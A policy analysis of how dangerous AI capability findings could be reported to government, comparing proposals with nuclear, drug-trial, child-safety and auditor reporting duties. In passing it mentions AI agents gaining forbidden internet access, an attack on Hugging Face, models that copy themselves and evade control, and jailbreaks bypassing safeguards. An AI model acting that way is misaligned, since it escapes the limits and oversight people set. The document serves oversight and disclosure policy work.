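Under the plan, a finder reports such a capability to a "coordinator", preferably an office inside the US government. The coordinator's staff check what kind of danger the report describes and pass noteworthy reports to a working group of "defenders", the organisations that can act on them. O'Brien and colleagues tentatively suggest that the Department of Health and Human Services lead the group on biological weapons and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) the one on hacking. Defenders can also be private companies, such as those that make DNA to order and can screen their customers' orders. The coordinator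 itself would handle dangers that no agency is clearly responsible for, such as a model that can copy itself and evade control.

O'Brien and colleagues expect 100 to 1,000 reports a year, mostly from the five to ten companies that develop the most advanced models. They estimate that the office would need 15 staff and about $8 million a year, including $6 million for staff. That is $8,000 to $80,000 per report. They adapted the budget from CISA's work on software vulnerabilities, so it is only a rough guide. The budget is much smaller than the British AI Security Institute's £66 million, but the office would sort findings and would not have to test models.

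The estimate is now more than two years old. Kraprayoon, O'Brien and Ee (2024) wrote in a companion memo, *An Early Warning System for AI-Powered Threats to National Security*, that there was no immediate concern that existing models could meaningfully help malicious actors threaten national security. Mythos and Astra have since made that judgment out of date. They proposed starting with a small office and enlarging it as the evidence of danger grew, so Kraprayoon, O'Brien and Ee would presumably want a larger one today.

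### Why finders stay silent

O'Brien and colleagues list several reasons someone with a finding might not tell the government. Companies fear that an agency with poor security will leak their trade secrets or harm their reputation. Many employees and contracted evaluators have signed confidentiality agreements, and in 2024 they had no whistleblower protection. Finders also lack an obvious place to send a voluntary report.

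Some finders could face prosecution. If a model works out nuclear secrets, the person who prompted it might have broken the laws on classified information. Checking that a model's recipe for an illegal drug works could mean making the drug. A safe harbour that covered only breach of contract would not protect the finder in either case.

The coordinator would offer a standard online form and work with Congress and other agencies on legal protection for people who report. O'Brien and colleagues want the protection to cover retaliation by "contracting parties" as well as employers. That would help a testing company, which the AI Whistleblower Protection Act would probably not protect.

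### Who must report and who may

The office would accept reports from anyone, but only developers would have to report. O'Brien and colleagues give the example of academic researchers who discover that an unreleased AI tool can help design dangerous viruses. If the law requires the company to report, the researchers tell the company and the company tells the office. If there is no such law and the company doesn't report the finding, the researchers may go to the office through a whistleblowing channel.

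O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that there is no clear way to settle a dispute between a contracted evaluator and a developer over how serious a finding is. They suggest common categories, modelled on a system CISA uses to decide which software flaws to track and which to act on. The categories would narrow disagreements but not end them, since, as they point out, one person might take "high" to mean 10 expected deaths and another 1,000 or more. The coordinator's staff would still have to use judgment in deciding whether to pass on each report.

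Kolt and colleagues also start with the developer, but they would share evidence of dangerous capabilities more widely, with government, other participating developers and chosen independent experts. O'Brien and colleagues would limit early knowledge of a capability to those who need it, so that defenders have as long as possible to prepare. A rival that hears about a finding can check its own model, but each additional recipient could leak it.

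Kolt and colleagues describe a voluntary version of their scheme and a compulsory one. In the voluntary version, developers might pay a deposit and get it back gradually as they report in good faith. The compulsory version would protect developers from legal liability arising from their reports and could penalise negligent or deliberate misreporting. In both, independent experts would receive findings and advise on them, but would have no duty to report findings themselves.

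Pistillo and Stix (2024), who both worked at Apollo Research, argue in *Pre-Deployment Information Sharing* that developers should report much earlier. They propose breaking each dangerous capability into "precursory capabilities", simpler skills that the dangerous one requires. For instance, a model cannot reason about undermining human oversight until it can reason that other people can affect it. Developers would tell a government AI safety institute as soon as an internal test revealed one of these skills. Institutes in different countries would then share the information.

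Early reports would give officials more time and reduce their reliance on a single disputed threshold. There would also be far more of them, and most would describe skills that are harmless on their own. Pistillo and Stix's proposal would not create a legal duty, because it relies on the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, in which companies promised to share some information with trusted bodies.

*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, a 2025 paper with 34 authors, deals with a wider range of problems, including bad mental health advice. Longpre and Appel summarise its proposals in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*. A user or researcher would fill in a standard report describing the system, the flaw and how to reproduce it. A Disclosure Coordination Center would send the report to everyone affected and, after a delay, to the public. The centre would therefore alert all the developers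 whose models share a flaw, where researchers often tell only one. Developers would also promise not to sue researchers who followed their rules for testing.

| Proposal | What to report | Who must report | Who else may report | Who receives the report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| O'Brien and colleagues | Dual-use capabilities | Developers of the most advanced models, if Congress agrees | Evaluators, researchers and employees | A government coordinator, then defenders |
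| Kolt and colleagues | Test results, dangerous capabilities and incidents | Developers, in the compulsory version | Developers, in the voluntary version | Government, participating developers and chosen experts |
| Pistillo and Stix | Precursors of dangerous capabilities | Nobody by law, though developers would have promised to | Not covered | Government AI safety institutes |
| Longpre and Appel | Flaws in AI systems | Nobody | Users and researchers | A coordination centre, then those affected and later the public |

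None of these proposals would require an outside evaluator or consultant to report to an authority. At most, they would give outsiders permission to report and somewhere to send the report.

### Why a capability is harder to disclose than a software flaw

O'Brien and colleagues based their plan loosely on coordinated vulnerability disclosure, the usual practice in software security. Someone who finds a flaw in a program normally tells the vendor privately, allows it a limited time, often a few months, to fix the flaw, and then publishes. If the flaw affects several vendors, the CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University can alert them all and arrange when to publish. The center has accepted such reports since 1988, according to *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026).

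The deadline gives the finder leverage, because even a vendor that thinks a flaw is minor has a reason to fix it before the public finds out.

AI companies have only partly adopted this practice for jailbreaks, which are techniques for bypassing a model's safeguards. Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that OpenAI and Anthropic run reward programmes for jailbreaks involving biological and chemical weapons, but participants must sign confidentiality agreements that can silence them indefinitely. Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI exclude jailbreaks from their disclosure programmes or have no such programme. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper emailed SpaceXAI about a jailbreak that had produced step-by-step guidance on building a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply.

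Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose an independent clearinghouse that would grade each jailbreak against a common standard, then notify affected developers and governments at the same time. An independent grader would help with the disputes over severity that O'Brien and colleagues left unresolved. But the clearinghouse would accept only reports about models already in use. Barton-Cooper and Gleave also want an exception to confidentiality agreements so that testers can notify governments, which is very close to the clause that the testers in the invented case need.

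The software model suits jailbreaks fairly well because a developer can usually block one after hearing about it. A dangerous capability is harder to remove. The developer can filter the model's answers, restrict access or delay the release, but the ability may remain in the model. Other companies will also probably be able to train similar models more cheaply later. If the developer has published the model's weights, it cannot restrict access. Much of the remedy therefore lies outside the company. Better screening of DNA orders, for example, depends on DNA manufacturers and the agencies that advise them.

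This weakens the case for telling only the vendor first, because the vendor is one of several organisations that need to act. It also makes a publication deadline dangerous. News of a software flaw encourages users to install the fix, but news that a model can help build a weapon may reach attackers before any defence exists. O'Brien and colleagues' plan works only if attackers do not know about the capability or cannot get a model that has it, and a finder who threatened to publish would put that at risk.

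Hacking ability is a partial exception. In another example, O'Brien and colleagues imagine a developer that discovers partway through training that its model can attack critical infrastructure. Federal agencies use the model to find weaknesses and get them fixed. A year later a hostile country builds a similar model, but its attacks achieve very little. Biological threats have no equally quick remedy, though some of the same tools may help researchers design vaccines.

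### What happened to Executive Order 14110

The United States briefly had part of such a system. In October 2023 President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which told the Commerce Department to make developers of the most powerful models report their safety test results. The requirement initially applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, or 10²³ for those trained mainly on genetic sequences. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security received the reports. Pistillo and Stix note that the bureau later proposed a rule requiring quarterly reports and allowing it to ask follow-up questions.

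O'Brien and colleagues thought this system was fragile. The order relied on a power the government had previously used only for limited surveys of the defence industry, so a court might have rejected its use for permanent reporting. The bureau was also poorly placed to share what it learned with other agencies.

President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, as Digital Policy Alert records, so the proposed rule no longer had an order to carry out. Kraprayoon and colleagues had already suggested voluntary agreements between finders and the government in case compulsory reporting ended. For instance, an agency could promise to keep a company's information confidential and not use it in an antitrust case.

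As of December 2026, the United States does not appear to have an office that takes capability findings from any finder. The nearest equivalent is Gold Eagle, a federal clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities discovered with AI. According to Mondaq's *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing*, the Treasury, CISA and the Department of War manage it under Executive Order 14409, and companies take part voluntarily. Gold Eagle checks reports, removes duplicates and helps get fixes to affected organisations. *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (Geller, 2026) reports that experts consider the government's promises for Gold Eagle overblown but think it could help organisations decide what to fix first.

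Gold Eagle could handle a report that Astra had found a flaw in a particular browser. But its stated functions do not include assessing the implications of a model's ability to find such flaws, and a biological finding would be outside its scope.

Researchers have also built a reporting tool, FLARE-AI, which was released in July 2026. It produces standard reports about AI flaws and can send them into the CERT Coordination Center's process. It asks for six to 30 pieces of information, according to DCOD's *Signalement des failles d'IA* (2026). The finder chooses who receives the report. A bill in Congress would go further by having the National Institute of Standards and Technology write standards for reporting flaws and keep a central database, according to El Destape's *La herramienta que las tecnológicas no quieren que conozcas*.

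### Leaks, spies and weak reports

A central office would collect some of the most sensitive information in the AI industry. A foreign intelligence service that obtained a list of which models can help with which weapons would know whose weights to steal, even if the list contained no technical details.

CISA's recent experience shows that this worry is realistic. The agency coordinates other people's vulnerability reports, and O'Brien and colleagues name it as one of four possible homes for the coordinator. In May 2026 a journalist alerted CISA that keys to its internal cloud systems were in a public code repository. Help Net Security's *CISA folds its own hard-won lessons into coordinated vulnerability disclosure guidance* (2026) reports that the researcher who found the keys had sent nine emails without getting an answer. He had also tried CISA's disclosure platform, which was meant for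 flaws affecting the wider community, not for problems at CISA itself.

CISA published a frank account of what went wrong, and the problems look fixable. A coordinator could also hold less information. O'Brien and colleagues propose leaving out of reports a model's architecture, training data and training methods, which defenders rarely need and competitors would want. Kolt and colleagues suggest sending some findings to only a few agencies and removing the developer's name from the copies that competitors see. They admit readers might still guess the developer from the tests described.

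Pistillo and Stix propose tightening security as a capability approaches the danger threshold, and classifying the information if necessary. Classification would best protect the most serious findings, but it could prevent a DNA manufacturer from seeing them if its staff lack clearance.

FLARE-AI keeps no reports on its own servers, so it has no central store to steal from. But no single office necessarily sees every report, so nobody may notice that several developers' models have acquired the same ability. Detecting that pattern is one of the best reasons to have a clearinghouse, so some central record is probably worth the risk of theft. It would need much better security than an ordinary public reporting form.

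Low-quality reports are a more ordinary problem, but they could easily overwhelm 15 people. O'Brien and colleagues warn that independent finders may send many reports of low credibility, some of which could still be important. They also warn that vague definitions could lead companies to report too much to avoid liability.

Software security gives some idea of how fast the number of reports can grow. The main public catalogue of software vulnerabilities was adding an average of 174 records a day in 2026, up from 132 in 2025, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Companies to Play Bigger Role in CVE Program, Says CISA* (2026). At that rate, it gains more records in six days than O'Brien and colleagues' highest estimate of capability reports in a year, though the comparison is imperfect because there are far more programs than frontier models. Lindsey Cerkovnik, who is responsible for vulnerability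 coordination at CISA, said that some AI tools were finding valid flaws while others were perhaps finding "things with less value". The same tools could fill a capability office's inbox with plausible but worthless reports.

O'Brien and colleagues suggest giving trusted finders, such as developers, established evaluators and known specialists, an electronic signature that marks their reports as high priority. This seems sensible, although an unknown researcher with a real discovery might wait a long time for an answer. A standard form would also help, especially if it had a field for what the finder compared the model with. Kolt and colleagues emphasise this comparison for biology, where the important question is how much a model adds to what people can do without AI.

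### The invented case with a central office

Suppose the United States had set up O'Brien and colleagues' coordinator and required developers to report to it. The developer in the invented case thinks its result is minor. If the common standard required developers to report any substantial help to novices, regardless of safeguards, the developer would still have to report and could attach its evidence about the safeguards. If the standard covered only the risk remaining after safeguards, the developer could honestly conclude that it had nothing to report.

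The testers and the biologist could then report directly to the coordinator, provided the law protected them from being sued for breach of confidence. The testers might have an electronic signature that moved their report up the queue. The coordinator's staff would send the report to the biological working group, whose specialists could read the transcripts and ask the developer for its safeguard tests. The group could also arrange tests of rival models to find out whether the ability was widespread. The testers' contract with a competitor might stop them from revealing this themselves.

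However, the plan gives the coordinator no power to delay the release, and no one would have the final say on whether the biologist or the developer was right. The working group might finish its assessment within four weeks, but changing how DNA manufacturers screen their orders would probably take longer.

Kolt and colleagues' scheme would also warn participating rivals so that they could check their own models, but it depends on the developer reporting the result. Longpre and Appel's centre is mainly for independent researchers, who cannot test the model until it is on sale. Under Pistillo and Stix's proposal, the developer should have told a government institute when an internal test first showed one of the simpler skills behind the result, perhaps before anyone had set a release date.

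## Nuclear suppliers and drug trials: the cost of duplicated reports

None of the plans for a central office would require outside evaluators to report dangerous findings. One worry about such a requirement is that the authority would receive every finding twice. In nuclear power and drug trials, as in frontier AI, several parties often hold different parts of a safety finding, and both fields have had rules for decades on who must report it.

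### The nuclear rule

The Code of Federal Regulations' *Reporting of Defects and Noncompliance* (1977), usually called Part 21, requires companies that build, own or run nuclear plants to report safety defects to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). The same duty applies to companies that supply "basic components", the parts on which a plant's safety depends. Directors and senior officers are personally responsible for notifying the NRC.

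Safety-related testing, inspection, analysis and consulting also count as basic components, even if the company doing the work did not supply the hardware. An engineering firm that sells only advice can therefore have its own duty to report. But directors must notify the NRC only about components their own organisation is responsible for. A consultant would probably have to report a dangerous error in its own safety analysis, but perhaps not a cracked pump it noticed elsewhere in the plant.

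Part 21 goes further when a plant wants to use a part from a manufacturer's standard catalogue in a safety role. A company, which can be an outside tester, must first confirm that the part is good enough, and must report defects in the parts it has approved. The manufacturer is exempt, though it may report voluntarily. The American state AI laws do the reverse, binding the company that made the model but not the one that tested it.

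A nuclear supplier must report a defect even if nobody has been hurt. The process starts with a "deviation", usually a departure from the technical requirements in the purchase contract. The deviation becomes a reportable defect if it could create a substantial safety hazard, meaning a major reduction in the protection of the public. Such a defect is much more like a capability finding than like an incident. However, the supplier can compare the part with a written specification, while the testers in the invented case have no agreed document stating how much help to a novice is too much.

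| Step | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Evaluate the deviation | 60 days after discovery, or send the NRC an interim report by then |
| Tell a director or responsible officer about a defect | 5 working days after completing the evaluation |
| Director gives the NRC first notice | 2 days after receiving the information |
| Director gives the NRC written notice | 30 days after receiving the information |
| Supplier that cannot evaluate the deviation tells its customers | 5 working days after deciding that it cannot |

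These deadlines would be too slow for many AI findings. A company could take about 69 days after "discovery" to give first notice of a defect, and discovery happens only when somebody finishes the document that first identifies the deviation. If OpenAI had written up its agents' forbidden internet access on 26 May 2026, the 60 days for evaluation would have ended on 25 July, almost two weeks after the attack on Hugging Face. The duty to tell a director is still a good idea, because it would at least have required OpenAI's staff to evaluate the early signals and pass a serious conclusion upwards.

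### When a supplier cannot judge the defect

A valve maker may know that a batch of valves is thinner than the contract required but not whether a plant would still be safe with it, because that depends on the rest of the plant. Under Part 21, a supplier that decides it cannot evaluate the problem must tell the purchasers or affected plant owners, who then evaluate it. Suppliers therefore have a relay duty for deviations they cannot judge, in addition to a parallel duty for defects they can.

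It makes sense to send the problem to somebody who knows more about the plant. Suppliers must also keep a list of their purchasers for ten years, and a report to the NRC must include the number and location of the affected components, as far as the company knows them. A report about a defect at one plant can therefore alert officials to the same part elsewhere. In the Irregular cases, only the contractor could have produced a list of affected clients.

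However, the relay could fail in the invented case. Until the testers hire the biologist, they cannot judge the result, so they would only have to tell the developer, which thinks it minor. Once she tells them it is serious, they can judge it, so they would have to report it themselves. A tester could therefore avoid trouble with its client by not hiring a biologist. An AI version of the rule would need to require testers to have the relevant expertise, or let them send the authority a result that nobody has yet interpreted.

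Part 21 also addresses two problems that private AI contracts do not solve. Companies must state in their purchase contracts when Part 21 applies, so suppliers know about their reporting duty from the start. A director who knowingly and consciously fails to notify the NRC also faces a civil penalty, whereas the FRONTIER Act sets no fine for a verifier that fails to report.

### The excuse for people who know the NRC has been told

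A director does not have to notify the NRC of a problem, or have it evaluated, if he has "actual knowledge" that someone has already notified the NRC in writing. Plant operators who evaluate defects and report them under certain other NRC rules also satisfy Part 21, so they do not have to report the same defect twice.

This excuse improves on an ordinary backstop duty, which requires an evaluator to report only if the developer fails to, because the evaluator may never learn of that failure. Under Part 21, a supplier that doesn't know whether anyone has told the NRC must report. Under a similar rule for AI, a developer would have a reason to send its evaluators proof that it had filed, since otherwise they would have to report too.

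The purpose clause in Part 21 refers to the NRC being "adequately informed" of a defect, but the operative rule excuses others from reporting once the NRC has written notice of it. A brief report that played down the danger might therefore be enough to excuse everyone else. This matters more for a biological test whose meaning is in dispute than for a broken valve, which the NRC can inspect.

### How drug-trial reports multiplied

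In a drug trial, the doctor who runs the trial at a hospital is called the investigator. The investigator must immediately tell the sponsor, usually the drug company, about serious harm to a patient. The sponsor decides whether the case needs an urgent report. If it does, the sponsor has 15 days to inform the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and all participating investigators, according to WCG, a clinical research company.

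This arrangement suits drug trials because investigators and sponsors know different things. If a patient has a heart attack, the investigator knows that patient's history but may have treated only a few people with the drug. The sponsor can compare heart attacks across every hospital in the trial, including among patients who did not get the drug. Sending the report back to all the investigators also helps them protect their own patients. Similarly, when one outside team testing an AI model finds a serious result, the developer could usefully tell the other teams.

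It also creates a lot of paperwork. Investigators may have to pass each report to an ethics board, and NIH's *Guidance on submitting IND safety reports to the IRB* tells the agency's researchers to submit every one. In a trial at 50 hospitals with separate boards, one event could generate 101 copies: one for the FDA, 50 for investigators and 50 for boards. Before the FDA changed its rule in 2010, a small survey of trial sites found that staff spent a median of 15 minutes and $22 processing each report. Across 50 hospitals, that would be roughly 12 hours and $1,100. Few of the reports changed how sites ran their trials or what they told patients, although many sites did not answer the survey.

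Sponsors had been sending the FDA individual cases even when they had little reason to think the drug had caused the harm. A new rule, which took effect in March 2011, limited urgent reports to cases where some evidence suggested that it had. The FDA explained the change in final guidance in December 2012.

Jonathan Jarow, a senior medical adviser at the FDA, and his colleagues later tested whether the reports had improved. In a review published in 2016, they examined a random sample of 160 urgent reports that companies had sent to the FDA's cancer office in 2015 and judged only 22 (14%) informative. RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals, describes the other 86% as uninformative or outside the FDA's criteria. The sample was small and came from one office, but even allowing for chance, the true share of informative reports there was probably no higher than about 20%.

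The office received an average of 17,686 urgent reports a year from 2006 to 2014. The number per drug application rose slightly after the rule took effect, when it should have fallen. Jarow and colleagues warned that uninformative reports can hide real safety signals. Jarow also complained that sponsors "pull the fire alarm" too often, according to Pink Sheet's *Industry Needs To Submit Fewer Safety Reports, US FDA Official Says*.

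The FDA was still trying to reduce over-reporting almost 15 years after the rule took effect. In December 2015, it issued draft guidance on how sponsors should identify and evaluate important safety information (BioPharm International, *FDA Releases IND Safety Assessment Guidance*, 2015). It replaced that draft in 2021 and made the new version final in December 2025 (FDA, 2025), when it also issued guidance for investigators. RQA's *Sponsor responsibilities* (2025) describes the sponsors' guidance as an attempt to reduce "over-reporting" of events that do not reflect a real change in risk.

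The drug figures are weak evidence against a parallel duty. Sponsors alone decided what to send to the FDA, and the large volume of reports came from them. Copies for investigators and ethics boards added to the work at hospitals, but Jarow and colleagues studied what reached the FDA. A sole or relay duty can also overload a regulator if reporting too much is safer for a company than reporting too little.

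### The CyberTipline

The CyberTipline, the American reporting centre for online child sexual exploitation, has the same problem on a much larger scale. Federal law requires online platforms to report any child sexual abuse material they become aware of. The National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), a non-profit, receives the reports and forwards them to police, a role similar to that of the coordinator in O'Brien and colleagues' plan.

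For *The Strengths and Weaknesses of the Online Child Safety Ecosystem* (2024), Grossman, Pfefferkorn and colleagues interviewed 66 people, including police officers, prosecutors and staff at platforms and the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC). NCMEC's CyberTipline received 36.2 million reports in 2023. Officers were overwhelmed, but Grossman and colleagues concluded that volume was only part of the problem. Two reports could look nearly identical until an investigation showed that one led nowhere and the other led to a child in continuing danger. By NCMEC's count, police could act on only 49% of the 2022 reports.

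Some platforms sent incomplete reports because they had not invested in filling in the form properly. Others had good reason to report too much, because a platform could be fined $300,000 for missing illegal material and nobody would confirm in advance that it was safe not to report an image. One platform employee told the interviewers, "It's best to over-report, that's what we think", and then asked whether that was right.

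Duplicate reports made the work harder. Belgian police received more than 500 reports about one offender in five months, which can happen when a platform automatically files a report every time the same person tries to upload something. Reports could also go to different police forces, so a detective might not know that others were investigating the same suspect. Delay was also a problem. The Stanford Internet Observatory's *How to Fix the Online Child Exploitation Reporting System* notes that platforms had to preserve reported material for only 90 days, so it was often gone by the time police asked for it.

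Better handling can reduce some of this burden. NCMEC began letting platforms combine reports of widely shared images, and the Global Platform for Child Exploitation Policy's *2024 CyberTipline data highlights* lists this "bundling" among the reasons reports fell in 2024. NCMEC still received 21.3 million reports in 2025, according to its *2025 CyberTipline Report*, and only 48% of the images and 28% of the videos that platforms submitted were unique. NCMEC also publishes the names of companies whose reports often lack basic information, and says that three of the 12 on its latest list improved significantly in early 2026.

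An AI reporting office would probably receive far fewer reports than the CyberTipline. O'Brien and colleagues' highest estimate is 1,000 reports a year, and at its 2025 rate the CyberTipline receives that many in about 25 minutes. But the AI office's duplicates might be harder to recognise. NCMEC's software can match identical files, while two accounts of the same biological test might have no sentence in common. Giving every test a reference number that both the developer and the evaluator must use would solve most of that problem.

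The CyberTipline also shows why a report should include the sender's interpretation. One officer kept receiving reports about accounts that he suspected had been hacked. The platform listed the dates of password changes but did not give its own opinion, so he felt obliged to investigate the original account holders. Some platform staff leave out hunches for fear that a wrong one could damage a prosecution. Grossman and colleagues preferred the approach of a platform that gave its interpretation and repeatedly advised police to verify it. The testers' report should likewise include the biologist's opinion, with a note that she saw only some of the transcripts.

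### What duplicates cost: an invented calculation

The numbers in this example are invented and are not estimates for real companies. Suppose evaluators and developers both know of the same 200 serious capability findings in a year. Developers report 80% of them, and evaluators would report 60% if required to. Suppose also that they decide independently, so an evaluator is just as likely to report a finding when the developer has not.

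Under a sole duty, the authority learns of 160 findings, and 40 stay hidden.

Under a parallel duty, developers still file 160 reports and evaluators file 120. Both stay silent on 20% × 40% = 8% of the findings, or 16, so the authority learns of the other 184. It receives 280 reports, of which 96 are duplicates.

A backstop duty could let an evaluator stay silent if the developer shows it a receipt from the authority. In this example, evaluators see no receipt for 40 findings and report 60% of them, or 24. The authority learns of the same 184 findings, with no duplicate filings.

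The results depend heavily on the independence assumption. Evaluators may stay silent in the same cases as developers, perhaps because both rely on the same flawed threshold or because the evaluator fears losing its client. In the extreme case, evaluators still report 120 findings, but all of them are among the 160 that developers report. The parallel duty then adds 120 duplicates and no new findings, while the backstop adds no filings.

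| Rule | How evaluators behave | Findings revealed | Filings | Duplicates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sole duty | Do not report | 160 | 160 | 0 |
| Parallel duty | Decide independently | 184 | 280 | 96 |
| Backstop duty with receipts | Decide independently | 184 | 184 | 0 |
| Parallel duty | Speak only when developers do | 160 | 280 | 120 |
| Backstop duty with receipts | Speak only when developers do | 160 | 160 | 0 |

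The gain therefore depends on how often evaluators report findings that developers do not, so their overall reporting rate can be misleading. If evaluators reported only 20% of the findings that developers withheld, they would reveal eight more findings instead of 24, even if they still reported 60% of all findings. Lawmakers could increase the number of additional findings revealed by protecting evaluators from retaliation and setting clear rules for when to report. Simply asking for more reports might produce more duplicates.

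Even the 15-person office that O'Brien and colleagues propose could probably handle 96 duplicates a year, which is fewer than two a week. Reports about trivial results would be a much bigger burden. If only 14% of filings were informative, as in the FDA sample, the 280 useful ones would arrive with 1,720 useless ones, and the 96 duplicates would make up less than 5% of the total. An office worried about overload should therefore revise the reporting trigger and the form before it stops evaluators from reporting.

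### When a second report is worth having

The calculation counts only whether the authority has heard of a finding, so it gives a duplicate report no value. But a second report can show that the first was wrong or incomplete. If the authority had received OpenAI's report on Astra but nothing from AISI, it would not have known that their tests disagreed about how well the model stays within its limits.

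A second report is most useful when its author has separate evidence. Two reports based on the same transcripts may repeat the same mistake, and an evaluator that copies the developer's summary adds almost nothing. But a fresh reading of shared evidence can help, as it did when METR and Redwood read OpenAI's transcripts of the Hugging Face attack.

A receipt should therefore show what the developer reported, including how serious it considered the finding, not just that it filed a report. The evaluator could stay silent if it agreed and had no important evidence to add. Suppose evaluators disagreed with the developer on a third of the 96 findings that both parties would report under the parallel duty. They would file 32 more reports than under the simple backstop, bringing the total to 216. The authority would learn of the disagreements without receiving duplicate reports on the other 64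 findings.

In the invented case, the developer might report the biological result as minor and send the testers a receipt. Read literally, Part 21's excuse could then let the testers skip their own report, leaving the authority with only the developer's opinion. If the receipt included that opinion and the excuse applied only when the testers agreed with it, testers who disagreed would also have to submit the biologist's reading. The authority would receive two reports about one test, but it would learn before the model went on sale that the result was in dispute.

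## Auditors and tax advisers: the cost of breached confidence

Testers who sent the biologist's opinion to an authority would be reporting on the company that hired them. American auditors have had a duty to report on clients since 1996, and a 2018 directive gave European tax advisers one. Both professions need clients to tell them awkward things in confidence, so they are good cases for studying whether a reporting duty makes clients less candid.

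### When an outsider can stop misconduct

A company that sells shares on the strength of false accounts may gain millions. Its accountant earns only a fee, so a penalty too small to deter the company may be enough to make the accountant refuse to sign. Kraakman (1986), in *Gatekeepers*, asked when the law should hold people liable for misconduct that they did not commit and do not mainly profit from, but might be able to prevent. He gave four conditions:

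- The misconduct is serious, and no practicable penalty on the wrongdoer will deter it.
- The outsider does not already have enough reason of its own to step in, such as its reputation.
- The outsider can and will prevent the misconduct reliably, whatever the wrongdoer wants and whoever else it could hire.
- Legal rules can get the outsider to detect the misconduct at a reasonable cost.

AI evaluators plausibly meet the first two criteria. A $1 million fine is small next to the cost of a delayed launch, and an evaluator's wish to look independent competes with its need for the next contract. Evaluators fall well short of the third because no current law requires their approval before release. A gatekeeper in Kraakman's sense can withhold something, such as a signature, but an evaluator can usually only warn others, so its influence would depend almost entirely on a duty to report.

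Kraakman (1998), in *Vicarious and Corporate Civil Liability*, adds that a gatekeeper's assets and expertise matter, and that much depends on how easily wrongdoers can avoid hiring an honest one. A testing firm with 35 employees could not pay for the damage from a catastrophe, so the threat of enormous damages would deter it little more than the threat of bankruptcy. The threat of losing its licence might be a stronger deterrent.

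Some scholars doubt the whole approach. Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *The Limits of Gatekeeper Liability* (2017) argues that gatekeeper liability makes sense only if adding it to firms' and individuals' own liability deters wrongdoing more cheaply than the alternatives, which is very hard to establish. A sceptic could fairly say the same about AI, since developers' duties are so new that nobody knows how well they work. But those duties rely on somebody noticing when a developer fails to make a required report, and an evaluator is one of the few outsiders who might.

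A duty may also achieve little if it is not enforced. Eckstein and Shapira find that the outside advisers companies hire to help them obey the law are rarely held accountable for compliance failures.

### When looking for faults becomes expensive

The main objection to requiring an adviser to report is that clients will respond by hiding information, choosing a more compliant adviser, or not asking for advice at all. Arlen and Kraakman (1997), in *Controlling Corporate Misconduct*, show how a similar reluctance to seek information can arise even inside a single firm. They consider a rule that makes a firm pay for its employees' offences however careful it has been. Monitoring deters some offences, which saves the firm money, but it also produces evidence of the others that prosecutors can obtain and use against the firm, so the firm may choose not to monitor.

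In their example, five employees commit an offence if the firm does not monitor them, and the government detects each offence with a probability of 1/5. If the firm does monitor, only three commit an offence, but the probability of detection rises to 1/2. Let F be the fine for each detected offence and M the cost of monitoring. The firm's expected costs are:

- without monitoring: 5 × 1/5 × F = F
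- with monitoring: 3 × 1/2 × F + M = 1.5F + M

Monitoring prevents two offences and leaves the firm worse off. A larger fine only widens the gap.

The remedy is to make liability depend on whether the firm monitored properly. If F is twice M, a firm that does not monitor expects to pay 2M, while a firm that monitors escapes the fine and pays only M. Courts must decide how much monitoring is enough, and they may get it wrong. Arlen and Kraakman nevertheless think that even a badly specified duty will produce some monitoring. They prefer a mixed system in which a firm that does everything right still pays a reduced penalty, so that it bears the cost of the harm its business causes.

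Their model concerns crimes by employees, whereas a dangerous capability is not a crime and reporting it brings no fine. But a report can delay a launch, which gives the developer a similar reason not to look for one. As an invented example, suppose an outside test costs $1 million and has a 10% chance of finding something serious. Finding it early is worth $30 million to the developer, but reporting it would cause a delay costing $50 million.

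| Rule | Expected result of testing | Expected result of not testing |
|---|---|---|
| No duty to report | Gain of $2 million | 0 |
| Duty to report findings | Loss of $3 million | 0 |
| Duty to report, and a $10 million penalty for releasing an untested model | Loss of $3 million | Loss of $10 million |

The developer stops testing under the second rule and resumes under the third. Arnold and Llerena warn of the same problem with risk assessments. Even if the law required testing, the developer would choose what to show the testers.

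A firm that hires outside monitors still has an incentive to hide things from them. Arlen and Kraakman expect firms to withhold crucial information from outside monitors, such as the pricing and cost records that would reveal a cartel. They also warn that a firm can secretly renegotiate with its monitor, even if the contract rewards the monitor for reporting.

### The auditor's ladder

Section 10A of the Securities Exchange Act, which Congress added in 1995, sets out steps for an auditor who finds a possible illegal act while auditing a company with publicly traded securities. The steps start inside the company and can end at the federal regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC).

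| Step | Who acts | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Judge whether an illegal act is likely, tell management, and make sure the board or its audit committee knows | Auditor | As soon as practicable |
| Report to the board if the act has a material effect on the accounts, the company has not taken timely and appropriate action, and that failure would justify a non-standard audit report or resignation | Auditor | As soon as practicable |
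| Notify the SEC and send the auditor a copy of the notice | Company | 1 business day after the board receives the report |
| If no copy arrives, send the report to the SEC | Auditor | 1 business day after the company's deadline |

The auditor must report to the regulator only if the company does not. The company has one day to prove to the auditor that it has reported, so the auditor does not need to guess. An auditor who resigns at the last step must still send the report.

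The law also protects the auditor from private lawsuits over any finding, conclusion or statement in a report made at the last two steps. An auditor who went to the SEC earlier, perhaps because the fraud looked urgent, could not rely on that protection. The SEC can fine an auditor who wilfully fails to report, and anyone else who caused the failure.

Other parts of the same section make it harder for a company to win its auditor over. The auditor may not sell the company most kinds of consulting, the lead partner must change after five years, and the board's audit committee, rather than management, hires and pays the auditor. Congress added these rules in 2002, after Enron.

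### Twenty-nine reports in seven years

The Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal programmes for Congress, counted the reports that auditors and boards had sent to the SEC under Section 10A. The total was six by mid-December 1999 (*Review of Reporting Under Section 10A*, 2000) and 29 by 15 May 2003 (*Securities Exchange Act*, 2003).

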